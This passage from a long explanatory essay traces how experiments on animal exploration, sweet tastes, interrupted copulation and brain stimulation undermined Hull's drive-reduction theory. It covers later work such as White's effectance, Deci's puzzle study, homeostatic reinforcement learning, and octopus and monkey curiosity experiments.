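Brown's most serious alternative explanation for the monkeys' behavior was fear. A monkey shut in a dim, opaque box may be mildly anxious, and the sight of other monkeys or the familiar laboratory may calm it. This drop in anxiety would reinforce opening the door, just as silence reinforces a rat for turning off a tone it fears. Brown thought the sights and sounds that failed as rewards in Butler's experiments supported this account, since a large dog or the cries of monkeys under attack would be unlikely to calm a monkey.

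But a curious monkey that was afraid of dogs would also leave the door shut, so these failures do not favour Brown's explanation over Harlow's. Brown also had no independent sign that a boxed monkey was anxious. He did not claim to have proved it, so he needed only to show that anxiety remained possible. Going further would require measuring the anxiety, for example by heart rate, and showing that it fell when the monkey looked out.

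Most of Butler and Harlow's monkeys kept opening the door for many hours. This counts against fear of the box as the explanation, since one would expect monkeys to become less afraid as they got used to the box, and so to open the door less. Still, a monkey might stay uneasy for as long as it was alone.

A cleaner control is to keep the confinement the same and let the monkey choose what to see, as Humphrey did by offering two displays in the same chamber. A wish for relief from the chamber does not explain why his monkeys preferred one display to the other, unless some displays are more calming, and it is hard to see why a picture would stop being calming just because it did not change. If the monkeys looked at things to reduce their anxiety, they should also have avoided Humphrey and Keeble's frightening picture from the start.

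In 1955, Montgomery and Monkman tested whether frightening rats made them explore more, as it should if fear motivates exploration. Rats that had been afraid before they entered the maze explored about as much as others, and rats that became afraid inside it explored less. They concluded that fear and exploration compete. This is good evidence about rats in mazes but weaker evidence about monkeys in boxes, since fear may make a rat freeze, whereas a monkey can look out of a door without exposing itself to much danger.

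### Room to run

The large maze that rewarded Montgomery's rats offered more room as well as more to inspect, and Brown argued that experiments on novelty as a reward typically had this confound. The rats may have wanted to get out of a cramped space or to run.

Kagan and Berkun found in 1954 that rats would learn to press a lever for a chance to run in a wheel. The lever-pressing shows that running is a reward for rats, since a rat that simply runs in a wheel might do so only because it has nothing else to do. According to Belke and Garland (2007), letting an animal run briefly each time it makes some other response became a standard method.

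Hunger or thirst might still explain the running. Livesey, Egger and Meyer (1972), in *Wheel running, A rewarding activity for the rat*, tested this by comparing rats that had plenty of food and water with rats deprived of one or both. Rats deprived of both ran most, but the well-fed and watered rats also ran voluntarily, and in a second experiment they learned a response for the chance to run. So rats find running rewarding even when they are not hungry or thirsty.

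Running in a wheel can be rewarding even though it takes the rat nowhere new, so Montgomery's rats may have learned for the sake of exercise. If so, the experiment is not evidence for an exploratory drive, but it is still a problem for Hull. Nobody had identified a bodily lack that running in a wheel relieves, so a defender of Hull would have to add an activity drive to the list of drives.

In 1957, Chapman and Levy controlled for extra space by changing what a rat found without changing how much room it had. They concluded that novelty can be reinforcing even without extra space, but the effect disappeared when the rats were hungry.

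If fed rats had not shown the effect, a critic could still attribute all the learning to space. The lack of an effect in hungry rats is harder to interpret, but it counts against the idea that novelty is rewarding because of past meals, since hunger should then make novelty more attractive. It is also hard to reconcile with Hull's single drive, which hunger should have raised. Berlyne's theory of arousal can explain both this result and the behaviour of Montgomery's hungry rats. A simpler possible explanation of this result is that hungry rats are busy looking for food. Either way, novelty was a weaker motive than hunger in this experiment.

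Berlyne had also found that rats were more likely to enter and explore a compartment with several objects, such as wooden blocks, than one with few or none. Blocks take up floor space, so a rat that wanted room to run should have preferred the emptier compartment. But a timid rat might have preferred the blocks as something to hide behind.

In a modified version of Berlyne's box, later experimenters counted how often a rat inspected objects in an alcove at one end, while photocells separately tracked its movement in the main chamber. If a treatment only makes rats restless, it should increase movement without a matching increase in inspections.

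Gaining more space cannot explain the monkeys' behaviour, because a monkey that opened Butler's door could look out but had no more room than before. A critic therefore has to use running to explain the rats in mazes and anxiety to explain the monkeys in boxes. Brown could reasonably do this, since exploration may have more than one cause. But each explanation needs its own evidence, and the critic's case becomes weaker with each experiment that needs a separate explanation.

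### Tired of the old or drawn to the new?

Brown's last objection was that nearly all the available studies fitted stimulus satiation as well as curiosity. The animals may have tired of looking at one part of their surroundings and been relieved to leave it. In 1953 Glanzer found that rats were more likely to switch arms of a maze if he kept them longer in the arm they had just chosen, and usually less likely to switch after longer delays outside the maze. Both results are expected if a rat tires of a sight and then recovers. But time in an arm also makes it more familiar, and time away lets the rat forget it, so the same results would be expected if rats were drawn to novelty.

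William Dember separated stimulus satiation from a preference for change in 1956. He let rats look through glass into the arms of a T-shaped maze, one black and one white, then removed the glass and made both arms the same colour. The rats had seen black and white for equally long, so being tired of a colour gave them no reason to prefer either arm. Most entered the arm whose colour had changed. A defender of stimulus satiation could say that the rats were tired of seeing black on the left, for example, and not of black in general. But satiation with a colour in a particular place is very hard to distinguish from a preference for whatever has changed.

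### White's reply

Two years before Brown's book appeared, the Harvard personality psychologist Robert White reviewed much of the same evidence in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959). Unlike Brown, he argued that drive theory could not explain exploration, even with the two additions its defenders relied on, secondary reinforcement and anxiety reduction.

The persistence of the monkeys in Harlow's laboratory is strong evidence against secondary reinforcement, because anyone defending that explanation has to suppose that food or comfort keeps renewing the association. The argument is weaker for rats, because their interest in a maze revives a little less each time.

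White rejected the idea that strange things frighten an animal and that exploring them relieves the fear. He cited Montgomery and Monkman's finding that fear did not increase exploration. An animal trying to reduce its fear would also do better to avoid strange things, yet animals seek them out. These arguments do not refute Brown's suggestion that the box made the monkeys anxious and the view relieved their anxiety, since looking out would then be a sensible response.

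White also thought calling exploration a drive stretched the word too far. Hunger starts with a bodily deficit, produces strong and persistent stimulation, and ends with a definite act, eating. Exploration has no known deficit and no final act, and an animal may find it rewarding because it brings more excitement. Brown and White both distrusted the idea of an exploratory drive, but Brown thought the ordinary drives might explain the behaviour, whereas White thought no drive could.

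White instead proposed a motive he called effectance, an urge to affect one's surroundings and deal with them well. He called the ability to do so competence. According to Psych Web's *Competence Motivation*, an online textbook chapter, he held that such motives do not depend on deprivation and are never really satisfied. Hunger helps regulate a bodily process, whereas effectance improves the animal's abilities. Following the psychologist Susan Harter, *Effectance motivation* (2021), another online textbook chapter, describes three parts of the idea: the desire to produce an effect, the further aim of dealing with the environment effectively, and the resulting feeling of efficacy.

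A small child who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair is a simple example of effectance. The child is not hungry for the spoon and soon knows where it will land, but can make something happen every time. White thought that the reward lay in the activity itself, and that the motive operates when the animal has no urgent need. Effectance is useful because an animal that learned about its surroundings only when it was hungry or in danger would learn too little, and often too late.

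Robert Woodworth, who introduced the word "drive" to American psychologists, had an earlier version of this idea. Ryan and colleagues report that in 1918 he described a spontaneous tendency to be active and to explore, and mentioned the pleasure of being a cause. On this view, hunger and thirst often interrupt an animal's activity, whereas Hull would have said they start it. In 1958 Woodworth argued that animals need an exploratory tendency stronger than their anxiety.

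### Does effectance meet Brown's standards?

White's theory fits some of the experiments very well. Harlow's monkeys changed the state of a puzzle with every correct pull, and Kish's mice turned on a light. The theory fits less well when a rat enters the less familiar arm of a maze, because the rat changes what it sees but does nothing to the maze. Humphrey's monkeys produced a picture whichever display they chose, so the wish to have an effect does not explain why they preferred one.

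Brown's criticism of drives also applies to effectance. The usual independent evidence for a drive was the animal's earlier treatment, and White could not use it because he denied that effectance depends on deprivation. His theory therefore doesn't explain why Butler's monkeys opened the door more often after a longer wait. If the motive is always present and never satisfied, it is also hard to explain why an animal explores more at one time than at another. White could answer that interest in an object ends when the animal can do nothing more with it. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much is left to do with an object by some means other than watching when the animal stops.

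The feeling of efficacy is also hard to establish in animals. A child can sometimes report it, but in a monkey it has to be inferred. An observer who infers it from the monkey's persistence and then uses it to explain that persistence is reasoning in a circle, like the social scientists who explained herding by a herding instinct.

White's theory makes one distinctive prediction, that an animal should value an effect more when it causes the effect itself. An experimenter could test this by putting a monkey in a box with two windows that have the same view, one always open and the other behind a door that the monkey has to push. A monkey that only wants to see should use the open window, whereas a monkey that likes having effects should sometimes push the door. The experimenter would also have to rule out a liking for moving panels, for instance by adding a door that moves but reveals nothing.

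Neither White's evidence nor Brown's book included such a test. Researchers were slow to find ways to measure effectance, even in people. Harter and her colleagues began preliminary studies of schoolchildren in the early 1970s, and a concerted effort to study the motive in infants started only late in that decade. White's paper is therefore more useful as an argument against stretching the old theory than as a tested replacement for it.

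### Objections, controls and results

| Objection | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists infer the drive from the behaviour it explains | Vary the animal's earlier treatment and predict the behaviour | Butler's monkeys opened the door more after longer without a view, though they had also gone without company |
| Nobody measures novelty apart from exploration | Fix what each animal has already met | Berlyne's quiet-room rats preferred the novel stimulus; Sheldon's rats did so only once they knew the surroundings |
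| New objects may resemble food | Make each object novel for some animals and familiar for others, or rear animals on liquid food | Berlyne's rats preferred whichever of a light and a buzzer was new; Brown cites no rearing test |
| Exploring once led to rewards | Look for a decline when no reward follows | Monkeys kept looking and handling; rats' interest revived less each time |
| A view not yet seen cannot make a monkey push the door | Vary what the monkey lacks, and mask sounds from outside | Longer deprivation led to more looking; Brown cites no test with masked sounds |
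| A boxed monkey is anxious, and looking out calms it | Keep the box the same and vary the view; measure the anxiety | Humphrey's monkeys preferred some displays to others in the same chamber; Brown cites no measure of anxiety |
| Strange things frighten animals, and exploring relieves the fear | Frighten animals on purpose | Montgomery and Monkman's rats explored no more than usual, and less if they became afraid inside the maze |
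| New places offer more room to run | Hold space constant | Chapman and Levy found that novelty was rewarding, but not to hungry rats |
| The animal is only tired of what it has been seeing | Show both options equally, then change one | Most of Dember's rats entered the arm that had changed |

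## Why did psychologists give up drive-reduction theory?

Psychologists gave up drive-reduction theory during the 1950s and 1960s because too many rewards worked without reducing any measurable drive. These rewards included the chance to explore, sweet tastes, interrupted copulation and electrical stimulation of the brain. The last three together probably weakened the theory more than exploration did, because the theory should have explained food and sex best. Hull's followers could explain most of the findings, but their explanations left a theory that ruled out few possible results.

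Psychologists had known for decades that animals were curious. *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (Glickman, 1958), a McGill University doctoral thesis, collects the early reports. In 1901, for example, Edward Thorndike described a monkey that sat for long periods pulling a taut wire, presumably to hear it twang. But psychologists who studied learning treated curiosity as a nuisance. One wrote in 1911 that it drew rats into the blind alleys of a maze. Hunger, thirst and electric shock were also easier to control. So Hull's theory became popular after 1943 even though animals were known to explore. It ran into trouble when Montgomery, Butler and Harlow used exploring, looking and handling as rewards for learning something else.

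### Harlow's attack and Brown's answer

In *Mice, monkeys, men, and motives* (1953), Harlow argued that internal drives matter little to learning, and even less as the task becomes more complex. He pointed out that a very hungry baby screams with its eyes shut and takes an interest in its surroundings only after a meal. Monkeys in his laboratory learned to tell objects apart about as well soon after eating as after most of a day without food. They also stored food rewards in their cheek pouches and could swallow some just after a wrong choice, yet they learned which choice was right. If a fall in hunger reinforces whatever came just before it, some of the wrong choices should have been reinforced too.

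A defender of Hull could reply that the taste of the food, which did follow the right choice, had already reduced the monkeys' hunger a little. Brown made the same reply about saccharin, and both replies need evidence that a taste can reduce a drive.

Harlow kept the word "drive". He proposed that things outside an animal arouse drives of their own, and he used this idea to connect the monkeys at the window with those at the puzzles, and with rats that press a bar for light. Brown reasoned that if a monkey in a closed box has a drive to see, then looking out must reduce that drive, and the reduction could teach the monkey to open the door. Harlow's proposal therefore led back to drive reduction, although not to the reduction of a bodily need.

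Brown's reply is logically sound, but it removes most of the theory's content. If psychologists may add a drive whenever they find a new reinforcer, then a rat that works for a turn in a wheel has a drive to run, and a rat that works for saccharin has a drive to taste sweetness. Every reinforcer would have its own drive, so no experiment could refute the claim that reinforcement is drive reduction. Adding a drive in this way explains no more than adding an item to a list of reinforcers, as Skinner did.

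Researchers can still test a particular drive, as Butler did in 1957 by varying how long monkeys went without a view. But if a drive to see failed such a test, a defender could propose a drive to see things change, and the general theory would survive. Ryan and colleagues call this habit "drive naming" and object that it changed what "drive" meant. Their examples include a drive to avoid boredom, which the psychologist Isaac proposed in 1962.

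### Sweet water

In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested whether a reward has to be nourishing. They worked at Yale, Hull's university. They let hungry rats choose between two arms of a maze, one leading to water sweetened with saccharin and the other to plain water. The rats learned to take the saccharin arm. In other tests, hungry rats drank more of the sweetened water than fed rats did, although it could not nourish them.

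One explanation is that sweetness had become a secondary reinforcer, because a young rat's first food, its mother's milk, is slightly sweet. Sheffield and Roby replied that a secondary reinforcer should lose its effect when no food follows, but their hungry rats kept responding to saccharin. They concluded that the taste itself was the reward.

This experiment does not rule out Brown's suggestion that sweetness reduces the hunger drive without reducing the need, but a later finding makes the suggestion look less useful. Elliot Valenstein reported in 1967 that rats with plenty of food preferred sugar water to saccharin if the sugar solution was at least 3 per cent. During 30 days on short rations, however, they preferred saccharin to the 3 per cent sugar water. The underfed rats therefore chose the drink that could not feed them. Valenstein noted that this does not always happen, but that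 when it does, the animals may starve unnecessarily. If sweetness reduces the hunger drive, then these rats were reducing the drive without meeting the need that Hull supposed it to serve.

Bodily need still influences what rats like to eat. In *Food-Seeking Drive, Affective Process, and Learning*, Young (1949) described rats that reversed their preference between two foods when he changed what they ate before the test. The reversal took several days of practice, and so did the return to the original preference after he stopped the pre-test feeding. Young reasoned that if body chemistry alone determined the choice, the rats should have switched at once. He concluded that rats must learn to choose between foods, but that the state of the body determines which preference they learn.

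### Interrupted sex

In 1951 Sheffield, Wulff and Backer extended to sex the work that Sheffield and Roby had done with food. Male rats ran down an alley to a receptive female, and the experimenters separated the pair before the male could ejaculate. These males ran faster as the trials went on, while males that found only another male at the end did not improve in the same way. The encounter with the female must have left the drive that made the males run at least as high as before.

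Jerome Kagan found in 1955 that male rats learned better when they could ejaculate than when the experimenter stopped them earlier. But when Whalen gave males a choice in 1961 between an ordinary female and one whose vagina was closed, they showed no clear preference. Drive reduction through ejaculation may therefore strengthen the reward, but the males did not need it to learn.

Sheffield concluded from such results that the reinforcer is the act of eating, drinking or copulating, not the relief that follows. *Eight drive-reward combinations*, a later test of this family of theories, put rats in a runway either hungry or full, and with or without food at the end. Only the hungry rats that found food ran faster and faster. Hunger without food did not speed the rats up, although Hull's D should energise whatever tendency to run they already had. When the experimenters then changed the conditions,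 rats that were now full but still ate a little kept running for longer than those that no longer found any food, as Sheffield's theory predicts.

### Food that bypasses the mouth

Sheffield's account predicts that food will not be a reward if the animal does nothing to eat it. Neal Miller and Marion Kessen tested this in 1952 by fitting rats with a tube into the stomach. They injected milk through the tube when a hungry rat chose one side of a T-shaped maze, and the same amount of salt water when it chose the other. The rats learned to choose the milk side. They had neither tasted nor swallowed the milk, and the salt water had filled their stomachs just as well, so the nourishment must have made the difference.

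This is the best evidence that drive reduction alone can reinforce a response. Rats that drank the milk learned faster than those that received it through the tube, which fits Sheffield's view. Miller's group also measured hunger directly. In one experiment, M. Kohn gave rats 14 cubic centimetres of enriched milk by mouth, the same amount of milk by tube, or the same amount of salt water by tube, and then recorded how fast they worked for food. Another experiment measured how much milk the rats drank from a glass tube in the next ten minutes. By both measures, milk in the stomach reduced hunger and milk by mouth reduced it more, so Hull's theory would also predict that milk by mouth was the stronger reward.

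Garvin Holman extended the result in 1968. In his experiment, as Sclafani (2016) describes it, hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, immediately received a nutritious liquid through a stomach tube, and came to prefer that flavour to others. Food in the stomach was a less reliable reward for pressing a bar, and in a 1976 study the pressing declined. The time a stomach takes to register a meal may matter, because an animal must connect a bar press with something that happens soon afterwards.

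These experiments support the claim that reducing hunger is sufficient for reinforcement. Hull also claimed that reinforcement requires some such reduction, or an association with one. Miller and Kessen's results with rats do not establish that second claim, because a theory that explains one kind of reward may still be wrong about others.

### Pressing a lever for an electric current

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill, reported that rats pressed a lever that did nothing but send a brief pulse of current through a wire in the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a neuroscience blog article, explains that pulses to the septal area were most effective and that the rats pressed about as fast as they would for natural rewards. Olds later recalled getting the idea from the title of a 1953 talk by Neal Miller about motivating behaviour with electrical stimulation, which made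 him think stimulation might have a positive effect as well as an unpleasant one.

Olds reported that rats in one of his boxes stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even when it did nothing, because it lay under the only opening they could look out of. After that, they stepped on it about five times an hour at most. When the pedal turned on a rewarding current, they stepped on it 200 times or more in the first hour. According to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

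The rats received no food, water or mate, and nothing threatened them. A defender of Hull could still say that the current reduced a drive directly, by acting on whatever part of the brain registers relief. Since nobody knew what the current did, this was a reasonable guess. It implied that current should not be rewarding in a part of the brain where it increases hunger.

Miller's group had shown that current in one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, made animals eat. The animals also worked for food when there was none in front of them, which suggests they were hungry and not just chewing by reflex. In 1962 David Margules and Olds reported that rats would press a lever to turn on the current at such sites. If the current made them hungry, they were working to increase a drive. This comes close to directly contradicting drive-reduction theory, and it did not depend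 on any claim about curiosity. The only remaining defense was to deny that the eating came from hunger.

Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with transforming psychologists' understanding of motivation, emotion and reward. The paper also let researchers ask which parts of an animal's brain were active when it learned without an obvious need, so they no longer had to infer a drive from behaviour alone.

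### Hull and Spence revise the theory

Hull had begun to change his theory before any of these experiments. In 1942 Leo Crespi found that rats switched from a large food reward to a small one slowed down abruptly, and that rats switched the other way speeded up. Hull's 1943 book made the size of the reward affect habit strength, which grows gradually and should not collapse overnight. He therefore moved the size of the reward into a separate quantity, K, that could change quickly. Leaving out a term for the intensity of the stimulus, his later formula was

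E = D × K × H.

In this version, a rat with no drive will not run, however good the reward. Spence added K to D instead of multiplying them, so a rat that has eaten its fill can still run because it expects food. His version fits the behaviour of fed animals better, but it means that motivation no longer has to come from a need.

Hull also changed his account of reinforcement. A pellet can strengthen a response within seconds, long before it nourishes the rat. In his last writings he emphasized the sensations that a drive produces, such as hunger pangs, and held that a response is reinforced when these diminish. He died in 1952, the year before Harlow's paper, so Harlow's criticism cannot have caused these revisions.

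In 1956, Spence went further and tentatively suggested that animals may learn actions such as running or pressing simply by performing them in a given situation, without any drive reduction, and that drive reduction might matter only for learning involuntary reactions such as fear. O. H. Mowrer, who also worked with Hull's concepts, had proposed the opposite in 1947, that drive reduction matters only for learning voluntary actions.

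Others questioned whether psychologists needed the concept of drive at all. In 1958 William Estes argued that the sensations of hunger or thirst act on behaviour like any other stimulus, so there is no need for a general state that energises all behaviour. Robert Bolles wrote in the same year that psychologists spoke of drives because they did not know enough about the stimuli. Neither argument depended on evidence that animals explore.

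### Hebb and the best level of arousal

Donald Hebb kept the general drive but gave up the idea that only reducing it can be rewarding. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) complained that psychologists still relied on an outdated picture of the brain, in which nerve cells did nothing until something stimulated them, so the brain needed a drive to start it. Physiologists had found by about 1930 that nerve cells are active on their own, and Hebb had concluded from this that only the direction of behaviour needed explaining.

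An experiment by his colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott changed his mind. They paid students $20 a day to do nothing around the clock while seeing, hearing and touching very little. The students had food on request and were in no pain, but after perhaps four to eight hours of contentment they became increasingly unhappy. Some repeatedly asked for a recording of an old stock-market report. One student who needed money left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day. The students also became worse at solving problems, which should not have happened if the brain needed only nourishment to keep working well.

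Hebb based his explanation on recent work on the brain stem. Sensory signals reach the cortex by a direct route that carries information and by a slow, diffuse route that keeps the cortex alert. He called the second route's effect arousal and identified it with drive, which he compared to a car's engine rather than its steering gear, because both arousal and drive supply energy without direction.

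He then proposed that behaviour is most effective at an intermediate level of arousal. When arousal is low, an animal tends to repeat whatever raises it, and when arousal is high, it tends to repeat whatever lowers it. On this view, drive reduction is a special case that applies to starving or frightened animals. The proposal also explains why people seek out mild fear in thrillers and mild frustration in bridge. Berlyne later used a similar idea to explain why rats in a noisy room preferred a familiar stimulus.

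Hebb also preferred one general drive to a long list. He noted that the rewarding effects of incomplete copulation and saccharin were hard to explain as secondary reward, and warned that "We must not multiply drives beyond reason". But a theory of optimal arousal, like Berlyne's moving peak, can explain almost any choice unless an experimenter measures arousal beforehand. Hebb based his curve on general considerations rather than such measurements, and he called his ideas lines for future research. He admitted that not every mild threat or puzzle is rewarding, and that Olds and Milner's results were hard to fit into a single arousal system.

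### How much did exploration matter?

Experiments on exploration were one important cause of the decline of drive-reduction theory, but probably not the main one. Hull revised his theory because of experiments with food, and Estes and Bolles attacked the concept of drive itself. Experiments with saccharin and interrupted copulation showed that something could be rewarding without satisfying a need, and they didn't depend on a definition of "novelty". In the brain-stimulation experiments, the reward might even have increased a drive. Even without Harlow and Butler's experiments on monkeys, psychologists would have had good reason to doubt that reinforcement always requires drive reduction.

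After the exploration experiments, Hull's followers had to either leave the new behaviour unexplained or add drives with no known need behind them, and most added drives. The experiments also suggested, more clearly than those with saccharin or an electric current, that an activity could be its own reward. Robert White used them as evidence of this in 1959, when he argued for a motive to affect one's surroundings. Ryan and colleagues report that the historian Ernest Hilgard dated the end of motivation as a field to White's paper.

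That judgement deserves some caution, because Edward Deci, one of Ryan's co-authors, developed a theory of intrinsic motivation that descends from White's and so had an interest in the outcome. Their own account also names two other movements that replaced the old theories, neither of which needed a special theory of exploration. One followed Tolman's work with rats and explained behaviour by what people expect to happen. Julian Rotter, for instance, showed that changing someone's expectations can change what they do even when their past rewards stay the same. The other drew on evolution, including experiments in the 1960s which found that an animal's species can make some behaviours hard to train.

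### Paying people to solve puzzles

Deci took the idea of intrinsic motivation into experiments on people. In his 1971 study, 24 students each came for three sessions to work on a puzzle with plastic pieces that fit together into many shapes. In the second session, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved and paid the other half nothing. In the middle of every session, he left the room for eight minutes, and an observer secretly timed how long the students kept working on the puzzle when they could instead read magazines or do nothing.

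| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 only | 248 seconds | 314 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Never paid | 214 seconds | 206 seconds | 242 seconds |

The students Deci paid spent about 50 seconds less on the puzzle in the last session than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. A difference this large could arise by chance nearly one time in ten, so the first experiment alone was weak evidence. In another experiment, praise did not reduce the students' interest. Deci inferred that a reward reduces intrinsic motivation when people feel controlled by it, but not when they take it as a sign that they are doing well.

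Later researchers ran many more such experiments and argued about them for decades. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded from a review that rewards generally do little harm. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan disputed this in 1999 with a review of 128 experiments, in which tangible rewards that people expected tended to reduce their later interest in the activity. Followers of Skinner argued that calling an activity intrinsically motivated just means that nobody has yet identified its reinforcer.

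By the time of Deci's 1971 result, most psychologists already accepted that drive reduction did not fully explain motivation. But his measure, what people do when they are free to stop, became standard.

### Reward as a return to a set point

Drive reduction survives as an account of rewards that restore the body. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning, which combines Hull's idea with the mathematics of learning from rewards. They describe the body by quantities such as energy, water and temperature, each of which has a set point, or ideal value. Drive is the distance from the set points:

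D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the present value of a quantity, h* is its set point, and the sum runs over all the quantities. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

For example, suppose that n = 4, m = 2, and a mouthful of food raises energy by 2 units. These numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate the pattern.

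| State of the animal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units short of energy | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 units short of energy | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| At the set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 10 units short of energy and 10 short of water | 141.4 | 118.7 | 22.7 |

The same mouthful of food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and an animal that has had enough finds further eating unpleasant. Thirst makes food less rewarding, whereas in Hull's theory it adds to a general drive that energises eating along with all other behaviour.

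The formula also explains why an animal would benefit from seeking such rewards. Suppose that it values a reward one step later by a fraction γ of a reward now. Adding up its discounted rewards gives

Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁.

D₀ is the animal's starting drive, which it cannot change. If γ is less than 1, the animal can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives small. An animal that learns to maximize its total reward will therefore also learn to keep its body close to the set points. Hull had assumed that drive reduction helps an animal survive, whereas this derivation shows when maximizing reward also keeps the body near its set points.

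Keramati and Gutkin also had to explain why saccharin is rewarding, since it restores nothing. They proposed that the brain estimates the benefit of food from its taste and smell, before digestion. On this view, saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like something nourishing, and food delivered through a stomach tube is less rewarding because it bypasses taste and smell. This resembles Brown's reply but is more specific, because the estimate refers to a bodily quantity that researchers can measure.

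In drive-reduction theory, looking out of a window or taking a puzzle apart has no value unless it eventually helps the animal find food or keep warm. A modeller could add a set point for novelty, but would need an independent measure of it.

Researchers have since applied the theory to behaviour that Hull did not study. In 2017 Keramati and colleagues used it to model rats that give themselves cocaine, assuming that the rats take the drug to defend an internal set point. In their model, long daily access to cocaine shifts the set point, so the rats take more and more. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues have used drive-reduction rewards to train simulated creatures to find food while keeping their body temperature steady.

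## What have stricter experiments on animals found since?

Later experiments have confirmed that animals explore things unrelated to food, and that some will give up food or water for information they cannot use. The reasons are less clear. The best evidence for curiosity comes from rhesus monkeys, while a liking for signals of food explains most of the pigeons' behavior in these experiments.

### Zoo animals and octopuses

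Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges published the widest survey, *Curiosity in Zoo Animals*, in 1966. They gave objects, roughly scaled to each animal's size, to more than 200 animals from over 100 species. (Nagel's figure of over 200 species seems to be a count of animals.) Observers scored how much each animal looked at the objects or otherwise interacted with them. Carnivores and primates investigated more than herbivores, according to Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith's *Control and Complexity in Novel Object Enrichment* (1997).

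In Glickman and Sroges's tests, animals could earn a score for very different reasons. Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015) quotes their results for kangaroos. The oldest male began to eat the paper ball, and the experimenters stopped the test after two minutes of steady chewing. The youngest became so upset that it leapt blindly around its stall. Reptiles mostly ignored the objects, but one Orinoco crocodile lunged at, pushed and bit all of them. The old kangaroo may have been hungry, the young one was probably frightened, and the crocodile may have been hunting. Glickman and Sroges varied none of these states, so it is unclear from the scores whether an animal was curious, hungry, frightened or hunting.

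Comparisons between species have further confounds. A monkey can pick up a chain, but a kangaroo can do much less with one, so a low score may reflect the animal's body or the choice of objects. Zoo life also affects exploration. Max Planck Society's *Zoo life boosts curiosity* reports that orangutans in zoos explore objects more than wild ones do, perhaps because they have more time and energy.

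Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *Exploration and Habituation in Intact Free Moving Octopus vulgaris*, did vary hunger. They gave 14 octopuses clams, mussels and two Lego objects, a smooth block and a rough "snowflake". Each octopus got each object in half-hour sessions on seven consecutive days, once two hours after eating and once 24 hours after.

| Object | Sessions with no touch, hungry | Sessions with no touch, fed | Touches, hungry | Touches, fed |
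|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clams | 11.1% | 20.6% | 88 | 81 |
| Mussels | 7.4% | 13.2% | 100 | 92 |
| Both Lego objects | about 3% | about 3% | 771 | 792 |

Octopuses were nearly twice as likely to ignore the food for a whole session when fed as when hungry, but they hardly ever ignored the toys in either state. The total number of touches changed little for any item, so hunger mainly affected whether an octopus ignored the food entirely.

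The octopuses also treated the toys differently from prey. They typically held contact with food for 7 to 15 minutes and with a toy for about ten seconds. This answers, for octopuses, Brown's suspicion that a rat sniffs at a wooden block because it looks like a food pellet. Interest in the objects faded during a session, as it had in Montgomery's rats. The octopuses made 58 per cent of their contacts in the first ten minutes and 15 per cent in the last ten. The same team's *When do octopuses play* (2006) reports that nine of 14 octopuses later played with the Lego, mostly on the third to sixth days, and that hunger made no significant difference to play either.

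A day without food is a mild deprivation, and an experiment with 14 octopuses could miss a modest effect. Hungry octopuses touched the smooth block more often than fed ones did (450 times against 361) but touched the snowflake less often (321 against 431). Kuba and colleagues write that hunger increased contacts with both toys, but their counts do not support this. The safest conclusion is that hunger had no consistent effect on interest in the toys.

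### News that changes nothing

An octopus that touches a toy may be finding out about it or may just like touching things. To isolate a wish for information, an experimenter needs a reward that offers little besides information. The psychologist L. B. Wyckoff devised such a method in 1952. His pigeons pecked at a key that brought food during some periods and not others, with nothing to show which was which. Stepping on a pedal produced no food, but it turned the key one colour when food was available and another when it was not. Wyckoff called this an observing response because it only let the bird see which period it was in.

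Pigeons, and later rats, learned to make observing responses, which show whether food is coming. But a pigeon that knows no food is coming can stop pecking and rest, so the information had some practical use.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, removed nearly all such uses. Two rhesus monkeys chose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later, the monkey received either a large drink of about a millilitre or a small one of 0.04 millilitres, with equal probability whichever target it chose. After one colour, a cross appeared if the drink would be large and waves if it would be small. After the other colour, the same shapes appeared at random.

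Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always. Choosing it got them no extra water. The apparatus delivered the water straight into their mouths, so they did not have to lick for it, and they made errors on fewer than 2 per cent of trials with either target.

Knowing that a large drink is coming might still help a monkey enjoy it more, for example by letting it tense its cheeks to swish the water around. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested this in a second experiment. Whichever colour the monkey chose, another shape always revealed the size of the drink during the last 1.5 seconds, which was long enough to get ready. The monkeys could now choose only between knowing at once and knowing about two seconds later, and both still preferred to know at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colours, the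 monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they were not choosing a colour for its own sake.

These controls are stricter than any in Butler's looking experiments, where a monkey might have expected a view of the laboratory to be useful. They also distinguish wanting information from liking risk, because both targets led to the same gamble. The experiment used only two monkeys, but each made over a hundred choices on a typical day, so there is little doubt about what those two preferred.

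### What is early news worth?

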